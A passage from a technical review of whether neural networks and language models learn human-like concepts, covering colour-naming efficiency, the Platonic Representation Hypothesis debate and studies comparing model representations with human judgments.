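where $\pi(j)$ picks out a single human concept, $N_j$ is random noise, and $\mu_j$ on average only rises or only falls as the concept increases. Every concept in the shared vocabulary must have at least one variable. If turning the size knob moves one variable steadily upwards and turning the colour knob leaves it alone, the person can safely call it "size".

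Both parts of the definition matter, because a variable that mixes size with colour has no single name, and one that depends on size alone can still be useless if it scrambles the scale, for example by giving tiny and huge objects similar values and medium ones a very different value. Researchers often aim for disentanglement, in which each variable tracks at most one factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the condition against mixing alone.

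The definition also explains a failure called concept leakage. Suppose a network learns to report the shape and size of a small figure that always sits in the centre of the image. Later the figure moves, and a second program receives only the reported shape and size. If the program can predict better than chance whether the figure is near the top right or the bottom left, information about position has leaked into the variables labelled "shape" and "size". Leakage occurs even when people have labelled every training example correctly, and a test of label accuracy can miss it. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables cannot leak.

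Human concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a person would hesitate to call a variable "temperature" if raising the temperature had no effect on the machine's colour variable. Alignment is enough when the person heats the metal itself, because the machine registers both changes. But it doesn't ensure that the machine's temperature variable affects its colour variable, so raising the first directly might leave the second unchanged. Marconato and colleagues treat that connection as a further requirement, which is close to the third sense of a match, in which a concept plays the same role in inference.

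This standard is stricter than natural latents about how variables relate to each other, but it does not require agreement on predictions. Wentworth and Lorell accept any function from Bob's latent to Alice's, however convoluted, while Marconato and colleagues want a relation simple enough for a particular person to follow. How simple it must be depends on the person, and they suggest user studies to find out. A variable that corresponds to "intraepithelial" may be aligned with a doctor's vocabulary but mean nothing to the patient. They mainly provide a definition, with theorems about what follows from it, and do not show that ordinary training produces aligned variables.

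### Applying the theorems to real networks and people

The identifiability theorems compare one network with another, and extending them to people would require a human equivalent of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, which nobody can write down. The natural latents theorem is more promising for comparing networks with people because it doesn't depend on how either learner works. If a human concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and a network predicts those parts exactly as people do and has a variable that accounts for the dependence between them, then the network's variable determines the concept. The theorem guarantees a match only in what belongs to the concept, not that the network treats the same things as similar or acts on the concept as a person would.

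Researchers could test some of these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching datasets for sets of three variables in which each variable accounts for the dependence between the other two, which would indicate a stochastic natural latent. Finding many such sets that correspond to ordinary words would support the natural abstraction hypothesis far more directly than another theorem.

The negative results apply to real networks with fewer reservations. The stretched cat and fox example shows that even perfect agreement on predictions does not determine similarity, and the rearranged clusters example shows that near-perfect agreement can leave almost all of the layout undetermined. Both examples are constructions, so they show that a mismatch can occur but not how often. Training may heavily favour some of the possible solutions over others, and none of these theorems describes that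 preference.

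## Compression and communication as sources of shared categories

A preference for economy could lead separate learners to the same categories. More colour words make a language more precise but harder to learn, so a workable language has to fall somewhere between a word for every shade and one word for all colours. If there are few good compromises, people and machines might arrive at similar categories without copying one another. A natural latent keeps everything that two parts of the data share, whereas these categories discard information, so the theory needs a way to measure how much that loss matters.

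### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues published in 1999, sets that price. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, apply it to a speaker who names what she sees for a listener. Let $U$ be the state of the world, such as which colour chip is on the table. The speaker isn't quite sure of it, so her meaning $m$ is a set of probabilities over the possible states. $M$ stands for whichever meaning comes up, and $p(m)$ is how often $m$ does. She chooses the word $w$ with probability $q(w\mid m)$, and $W$ stands for the word she chooses. The best naming rule $q$ is the one that minimises

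$$\mathcal{F}_\beta[q]=I_q(M;W)-\beta\,I_q(W;U).$$

The first term is the system's complexity, the number of bits about the speaker's meaning that her words carry:

$$I_q(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m)\,q(w\mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)},$$

where $q(w)$ is the overall frequency of the word. The second term, $I_q(W;U)$, is the system's accuracy, the number of bits that a word gives the listener about the state of the world. The number $\beta$ says how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

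An invented example has four equally common color chips: crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt. After a glance at a chip, the speaker never confuses a red with a blue, but she gives the true shade a probability of 3/4 and the other shade of the same hue 1/4. She could group the chips with two words by hue, using one for the reds and one for the blues, or by darkness, using one for crimson and navy and one for scarlet and cobalt.

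Both groupings use one bit, because each splits four equally common meanings in half. Before hearing a word, the listener has two bits of uncertainty about the chip. After the word for the reds, two chips are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the hue words convey one bit about the chip. After the word for the darker shades, the four chips have probabilities of 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which leaves 1.81 bits of uncertainty, so the lightness words convey only 0.19 bits.

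| Naming system | Bits used | Bits kept | Objective at β = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and blue | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Darker and lighter | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

Of these four systems, the hue words are best for any $\beta$ between 1 and about 5.3. Above that, having a word for each chip is best.

Some consequences follow from the mathematics alone. The speaker chooses her word by looking only at her meaning, so the word can't carry more information about the world than about the meaning. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, then, no system can beat a single word for everything. For larger values, the best achievable accuracy at each level of complexity traces a curve that no language can cross. Zaslavsky and colleagues also use a result from the original theory, that an optimal naming rule has the form

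$$q(w\mid m)\propto q(w)\exp\big(-\beta\,D[m\,\|\,\hat m_w]\big),$$

where $\hat m_w$ is what the listener believes on hearing $w$ and $D$ is the KL divergence. As long as $\beta$ is finite, colours near a boundary should sometimes get one name and sometimes another. Blurred categories can therefore be efficient, although they look like sloppiness.

### Colour names across languages

Colour is the standard test because the human data are unusually good. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English and, for the numerical results, left out 15 languages with too few answers per chip. They represented each meaning as a blurred point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look.

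On average, the languages fell 0.18 bits short of the theoretical limit, compared with 0.70 bits under an earlier account of efficiency. The best-fitting $\beta$ was about 1.03, so languages seem to give accuracy only slightly more weight than simplicity. The optimal systems also resembled the real ones, with a dissimilarity of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. To check that the test wasn't too easy, the team shifted each language's categories around the hue circle to make 39 artificial variants. For 93% of languages, the real system scored better than every variant.

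The theory fails mainly for languages with the fewest colour terms. It predicts an early category for yellow, but these languages divide colours mainly into black, white and red.

Languages come close to the calculated limit on efficiency. This correlation fits the idea that pressure for efficiency shaped colour words, but a survey of existing languages can't show that the pressure caused them. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the same account beyond colour, and its evidence is also a fit between existing vocabularies and calculated ones.

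### Networks that invent colour names

Researchers can intervene on artificial speakers in ways they can't on languages. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a guessing game. The speaker receives a colour and sends one of 1,024 meaningless words. The listener receives the word and two colours, and must pick the colour the speaker saw. Success is the only training signal. The vocabulary is large enough to give each of the 330 colour chips its own name, and nothing in the training explicitly penalises using that many.

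Across seven levels of difficulty, 60 runs reached at least 95% success. Their naming systems lay close to the theoretical limit and used between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, nearly the same range as human languages. The networks used simple systems even when more complex ones would have scored higher. At the middle difficulty, an artificial system using 3.75 bits allowed perfect play, but the best pair of networks used 2.68 bits and got 98.8% right. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also got near-optimal systems from a different game, in which the listener had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

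Chaabouni and colleagues then varied how discrete the messages were during training. Networks limited to fully discrete symbols developed simple colour-naming systems. As the messages became more continuous, the systems grew more complex and eventually inefficient. This is causal evidence, at least for these networks, that communicating in discrete symbols limits complexity. The team concludes that efficient naming doesn't depend on biological constraints specific to humans. This conclusion holds for the networks' architecture but less clearly for their inputs, because the CIELAB coordinates used to represent each colour already encode how human vision spaces colours.

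Colour categories may also form without communication. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* looks for category borders in a network that learned only to recognise objects. It does this by retraining the network's output layer to match colours to samples.

### Many systems are near-optimal

A colour naming system can be near-optimal without resembling a human one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems by placing three to ten category centres at random on the colour grid and giving each chip the name of a nearby centre, with some blurring between categories. They kept only systems within the human range of complexity. All were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the human languages. Yet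 38% were at least as different from every surveyed language as a few examples the team had picked as clearly unlike human systems. The exact percentage depends on those examples, but the objection that efficient systems need not be human-like does not. This also explains why the rotation test was fairly lenient. Rotating a language's categories stops them from fitting the uneven shape of colour space, while categories built around scattered centres still fit it.

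Efficiency alone therefore can't explain why a machine would end up with human categories. The usual reply is that real learners have a limited choice among efficient systems, because they inherit words from earlier speakers, need them for particular purposes and see the world through particular senses.

Carlsson and colleagues tested the first two of these constraints together. In each generation of their simulation, a new speaker network learned from 300 colour–name pairs produced by its predecessor, played a communication game with a listener, and then named colours for the next generation. When they started the simulation from the 302 efficient systems that were unlike human ones, the average dissimilarity to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency improved slightly. Without communication, the systems became too simple, and about 6% collapsed to a single category.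 With communication but no passing between generations, many became more complex than any language in the survey. The full process also usually produced a human-like three-word system, even though the calculated optimum for three words looks wrong.

This narrows the choice considerably, though 0.25 is still some way from a match. Part of the narrowing comes from human data. The simulation used CIELAB coordinates and sampled colours according to an estimate of how often people need to talk about them, which Zaslavsky and colleagues had derived from the naming survey. When they instead assumed that people need all colours equally often, the languages' average shortfall rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, but the dissimilarity between real and optimal systems more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39. Communicative needs seem to affect which efficient system people use more than whether their system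 is efficient.

Communication can make a system's word use less human-like. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), agents first learned human colour names and then trained on a communication game. Their naming became more adaptable to context, but they also began using unexpected names, such as "gray", for some colours.

### Passing colour words through a language model

Language models might pick up the constraints of human needs and vision indirectly, because they learn from text written by people. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the 330 chips, mostly as red, green and blue values, and asked them to choose among 14 English colour words. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system, but many others did not. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B produced categories more like those of Mayoruna, a language in the survey, than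 those of English.

A model that names colours well could be repeating its training data, so Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment in which people passed invented colour words down a chain. They first assigned nonsense words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu" to colours at random. They then showed the model six examples per word and asked it to label all 330 colour chips. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation, for up to 13 generations. In the prompt, they called the colour values "features" and never mentioned colour.

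The four large models tested all turned the random assignments into efficient systems, making most of the progress within about four generations. Gemini 2.0 ended with systems covering the same range of complexity as human languages, while Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B drifted towards simpler ones. Smaller models did much worse, and 19 of their 20 chains collapsed to one word.

Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a human-like bias towards efficiency, and they have some evidence for it in Gemini. Rotating Gemini's final systems made them less efficient, though the same test was less conclusive for the other models. Gemini also beat a simple program that gave each colour the label of the nearest example, while the leading open models did worse than it. However, Imel and Zaslavsky ran this comparison with 14 words and 84 examples, and in that condition even Gemini only occasionally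 recalled 80% of the examples in its prompt.

The chains show that Gemini has a bias but not where it came from. If every learner in a chain is an ideal Bayesian with the same prior expectations, the chain provably ends up producing languages in proportion to that prior. Nobody has shown that language models meet these conditions, and a prior can itself come from human text. Colours are often written as triples of numbers between 0 and 1, so a model may recognise such triples as colours without being told. When Imel and Zaslavsky supplied CIELAB coordinates instead in the English naming task, even the best models did much worse, which suggests that familiarity with colour codes matters.

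They also tried a less familiar domain, circles that differ in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini did poorly when it received these as pairs of numbers. It formed increasingly compact categories over the generations when it received images, though the team showed only four sample chains and didn't measure their efficiency. They didn't determine how much of the bias comes from training data, instruction tuning or model size.

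### Compression and typicality

People's categories also have internal structure; a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, using membership and typicality data from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the clusters scored about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

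The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. Most models' correlations were below 0.2, and BERT's was 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories did worse on typicality than the input layer. A model could thus group penguins with birds without representing them as atypical. But a model might store typicality information somewhere that the distance between two word vectors doesn't capture, and use it when asked.

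The study's boldest claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of meaning. Its score for a set of clusters $C$ of the items $X$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

where $|X|$ is the number of items, $e_i$ is the model's vector for item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the average vector in cluster $c$, and $\beta$ is set to 1. The first term counts the bits needed to say which cluster an item belongs to, and the second measures how spread out the clusters are. Lower is better, and the models' clusters beat the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

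This comparison heavily favors the models. Shani and colleagues found the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that searches for the groups with the smallest spread, and that spread is exactly the second term. They then scored the human categories by their spread in the model's space. People didn't form their categories from those vectors, so the categories would almost inevitably be more spread out. The result confirms that human categories differ from the tightest clusters of a model's vectors, but it is weak evidence that human concepts are inefficient or that people give up compression to preserve meaning.

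It also doesn't contradict the colour studies, which scored human categories in a space modelled on human perception and found them close to optimal. A fairer test for birds and furniture would measure how far the human categories fall short of the best clusters in a space built from human judgments, such as the 66 dimensions fitted to the THINGS choices.

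## Comparisons of trained models with one another

In theory, two networks can make nearly the same predictions from unrelated representations, and many different ways of naming colours are efficient. Researchers can study how much separately trained networks differ in practice by comparing existing models.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, data such as photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows. People live in the same world that the data describe, so if the hypothesis is true, capable networks might end up with concepts close to human ones.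 The hypothesis is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about the same 1,024 captioned pictures.

### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs and training. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model's representation could support, and measured neighbour overlap (the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common) on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that could handle the most tasks had the most similar representations.

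"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision models with language models, which is a harder test because the two receive no input in common. The paper gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, it measured how many of the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model also had captions among the ten nearest to its caption in the language model. It tried every combination of layers for each pair of models and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models.

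The highest score was 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match lowered by noise or a poor match.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA, which compares all the similarities at once, and found only a very weak trend. It then switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable, but the paper's main evidence therefore covers only close relations, while the hypothesis is about the whole representation.

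### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks' representations may converge. First, each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so training on many tasks leaves fewer possible. Predicting the next word amounts to many tasks, because one sentence may require arithmetic and another geography. Second, if there is a best representation, large networks can get close to it, while two small ones may arrive at different approximations. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and if larger networks do so more strongly, the range of likely representations narrows further. These are hypotheses, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

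A further argument concerns what the networks would converge on. Imagine that the world is a series of events, and that a camera turns each event into an image while a writer turns it into a sentence. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Its best solution gives two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ vectors whose product is

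$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If waves and sand each turn up in 1% of observations and both turn up in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

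Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same image or the same sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so the two pairs have the same PMI. A learner that receives only images and one that receives only sentences therefore arrive at the same similarities, up to a constant.

In a test on real data, Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from how often colours appear near one another in small photographs, and others from language models. All of the layouts roughly resembled the layout of colours in human perception.

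Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of one image and one sentence per event is unrealistic. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that two datasets may have quite different PMI values. They also point out that a table of PMI values for billions of items would have to fit into vectors of a few thousand dimensions, and that it is unclear how the argument applies to language models, which train on a different objective. The argument describes one way a shared world could produce a shared representation, but it falls well short of explaining the overlap that Huh and colleagues measured.

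### Scores that rise with the size of the network

Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why larger networks get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number $d$ of neurons in a layer. Suppose that both networks' vectors for $n$ items are pure noise. Each neuron in one network will still correlate slightly with each neuron in the other by chance. CKA adds up the squares of these accidental relationships, so they can't cancel out. The chance score is about $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. For wider layers it is closer to $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons, compared on 1,024 items, would score about 0.8. Real representations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score but doesn't remove it. The chance level of neighbour overlap, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

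A network's depth affects its similarity scores because researchers usually search for the best-matching layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be above their average. For $M$ pairs, this gap grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, but it consistently favours deeper networks.

The remedy, null calibration, is to find out what the whole procedure would produce by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each belongs to a random picture, and then repeat the entire calculation, including the search over layers. After many shuffles they take the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed. They then convert the real score $s$ into

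$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score that chance could easily produce becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

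### Broad and fine agreement

A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the picture shows a car and the set contains only one other car, both models will probably choose that car as a neighbour. In a set of millions, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might choose a caption about the same make of car.

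In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 pictures and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection doesn't inevitably cause such a fall. When the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories, and what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is fairly coarse.

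Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. The newer models no longer followed the original upward trend when capability was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests, but the trend partly continued with two measures closer to text prediction. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions can't explain all of the disagreement.

One of their results complicates the distinction between coarse and fine. Agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% as high as agreement between two vision models on the ordering of all distances, but 77–85% as high within single categories of object. If the models disagreed mainly about fine detail, the percentage would more likely be lower within categories.

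Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that keeping the number of neighbours fixed as the collection grows tests agreement at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the disagreement is mostly about how fine the agreement must be to count as convergence. Shi and colleagues found a similar fall in overlap in their own data, from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images. But the overlap hardly changed for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Networks can therefore agree on fine detail, at least when they share a design, an objective and training data.

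*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. After calibration, this measure also rose with model capacity. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to agree as well, and the same happened for neighbour overlap when the distances to neighbours had to agree. The paper argues that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

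The tree may reflect less global structure than it appears to, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

### Whether the correction removes a real trend

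Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration could have hidden global convergence. The chance level of CKA varies by layer and is highest where the vectors spread over many directions. When researchers keep only the best score across layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best.

Suppose that a small language model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, respectively. The larger model has a lower calibrated score despite its higher raw score, perhaps only because one of its layers has an unusually high chance level.

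To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues measured how consistently language models' CKA scores with vision models rise or fall with size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Parameters | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
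| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened sharply or reversed in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. It survived in Pythia, where the threshold grew more slowly than the raw score. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

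This is a good objection to the claim that global convergence has disappeared, but it isn't much evidence that global convergence exists. There are only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the trend on LLaMA-1, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't.

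Shi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the neighbour trend. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A trend that changes sign with a routine preprocessing choice is a weak basis for claims about reality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This is a stronger claim than shared neighbours, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

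### Strong overall agreement, weak agreement nearby

Wu and Khosla appear to contradict Gröger and colleagues. They compared 16 language models on ordinary web text, using a version of RSA they developed that can give weight only to close pairs. Agreement between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

Wu and Khosla test whether two given models agree more about broad relations or close ones, while Gröger and colleagues test which kind of agreement increases as models become more capable. For example, two weak models might score 0.50 overall and 0.05 among close neighbours, while two strong models score 0.50 and 0.12. In both pairs, overall agreement is higher than agreement among close neighbours, but only agreement among close neighbours is greater in the stronger pair. The studies also differ in what they compare, since Wu and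 Khosla test language models against one another and consider the order of the distances, not just which items are neighbours.

The figure of 0.10 may overstate the disagreement. Close neighbours often lie at nearly equal distances, so a little noise can change their order. The same noise would rarely make a distant pair appear closer than a close pair.

### What predicts agreement

Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models, 435 pairs in all, to find properties that predict how similar two models are. Agreement was higher when the less-trained model of the pair had trained on more text or images, when both models were recent, and when both represented text. It was lower when one represented text and the other images. These properties tend to go together, since newer models usually train on more data, so the study can't show which of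 them causes the agreement. The largest models also had only 4 billion parameters.

In a comparison using single English words, language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for search and comparison) agreed more about common words than rare ones. The drop in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is. The pattern held for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

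Bangachev and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The rewritten versions usually overlapped more than the original vectors, particularly between images and text. Their explanation is that models share information about which attributes an object has, such as wheels or fur, but weight those attributes differently. This could also explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances. Objects that share many attributes will be close in any such model, while the exact distances depend on the weights.

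### A shared world or shared data

Huh and colleagues attribute convergence to the fact that all the data describe the same world. A rival explanation is that the networks learn from similar material, because people made or selected nearly all of it. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which is another human influence.

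Both explanations can be partly right. A network trained on photographs from the internet learns some regularities that come from the world and others that come from people's interests. Photographs of the sky are often blue because the sky is often blue, and there are far more photographs of dogs than of soil fungi because people like dogs.

The finding about word frequency fits either explanation. More examples of a word give a network a better estimate of what the word describes, but how common a word is depends on what people write about. Even if networks are converging on the real world, they seem to do so fastest for the parts people write about most.

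The results of Wu and Khosla's tests with invented words are harder to explain by a shared world. Agreement between language models was still 0.31 on lists of meaningless words, compared with about 0.48 on sentences with one word replaced by an invented one. The lists describe nothing, so this agreement must have another source, such as similar spelling patterns or similar ways of splitting text into pieces. Spelling can't explain why vision models agree with language models, so their agreement is better evidence for a shared world, although it is also weakest at the fine-grained level.

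Trained models may develop similar concepts because they learn from similar data or because their data reflect the same world. Comparisons of existing models can't separate these explanations, since nearly every capable model learned from material that people produced. A decisive test would change the data while keeping the world the same, for example by training one network on holiday photographs and another on images from automatic cameras. Game-playing systems that learn by playing against themselves offer another test, because they need no human examples. Shared data is enough to explain most of the agreement measured so far, but the world itself may also contribute.

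### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Models can agree with one another but disagree with people, as most vision models do on the starfish question.

Wu and Khosla found a similar problem with sentences. They compared one model's distances between intact sentences with another model's distances from intact sentences to altered ones. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely reduced the agreement, although the sentences describe different events. Much of the agreement on such sentences therefore comes from the words they contain. But agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when the change added or removed a negation, so the models were sensitive to some differences in meaning.

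Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to machine learning a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and misrepresent the horses, or represent "dog or badly lit horse" and be correct every time. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle which it represents, because the second network has the same ambiguity. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which is close to asking what role a concept plays.

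Two models can agree closely with each other and still differ widely in how well they agree with people. If the distances in two models correlate at 0.9, and one model's distances correlate at 0.5 with human judgments, the other model's correlation with human judgments could mathematically be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

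## Comparisons of trained models with people

Agreement between two models is a poor guide to agreement with people, so researchers also compare models with people directly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that, across a large collection of vision models, better classifiers were hardly better at predicting what people find similar. This contradicted an early guess that networks would become more human-like as they got better at their tasks. The correlation between a model's odd-one-out score on THINGS and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, was only 0.099. The better classifiers had learned the categories, since they did score higher on triplets where category labels, instead of human choices, determined the right answer.

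The training objective and the training data mattered much more than the network's design or size. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives got substantially different scores. Networks with different designs but the same objective got similar scores, although some were much better classifiers than others. Making a network larger didn't reliably raise its score. Models trained on captioned photographs, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed substantially better with people.

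Agreement also depended on the kind of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the triplets by the property that distinguished the odd one out for people. The models did well on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects, especially those models trained only on ImageNet. This may be because animals tend to look alike, whereas a crown and a throne are connected mainly by facts about monarchy that aren't visible in photographs.

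### What predicts agreement in language models

Studdiford and colleagues ran a similar survey of 77 language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and built a 30-dimensional layout from each model's 35,000 replies. The Procrustes $R^2$ between this layout and the human one ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, a 2021 model, to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B.

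The models differ in many ways at once, so Studdiford and colleagues analysed each ingredient alone, then fitted a regression with all of them. The regression estimates what each ingredient adds when the others stay fixed, with a separate baseline for each family of models. It explained 78% of the variation in $R^2$.

| Ingredient | Alone | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher agreement (t = 5.11) | 0.13 |
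| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the main vector | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Length of text the model can take in | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | No reliable effect | −0.102 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | No reliable effect |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | No reliable effect |

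Feed-forward layers process each word's vector separately, while attention heads bring in information from other words. The coefficient for instruction tuning means that a tuned model's $R^2$ was about 0.13 higher than that of an otherwise comparable untuned model.

Parameter count predicts agreement alone but drops out of the joint regression, which is less strange than it looks. Most of these models are transformers, a design whose parameter count is roughly

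$$N\approx 12\,L\,d^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the main vector. Doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, so large models are usually wide ones. Now suppose that only width affects agreement. Parameter count will still correlate with agreement across all the models, because it is a rough stand-in for width. But the regression in effect compares models of the same width and depth, and among those there is little variation in size left to explain anything. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that scaling up a language model doesn't help. The result only means that parameter count adds little once the model's dimensions are known.

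The negative coefficient for attention heads calls for similar caution. Models with more heads agreed better with people overall, and the coefficient became negative only after the regression accounted for ingredients that tend to accompany more heads. Studdiford and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap between the ingredients, but this reversal is still a weak reason to build a model with fewer heads.

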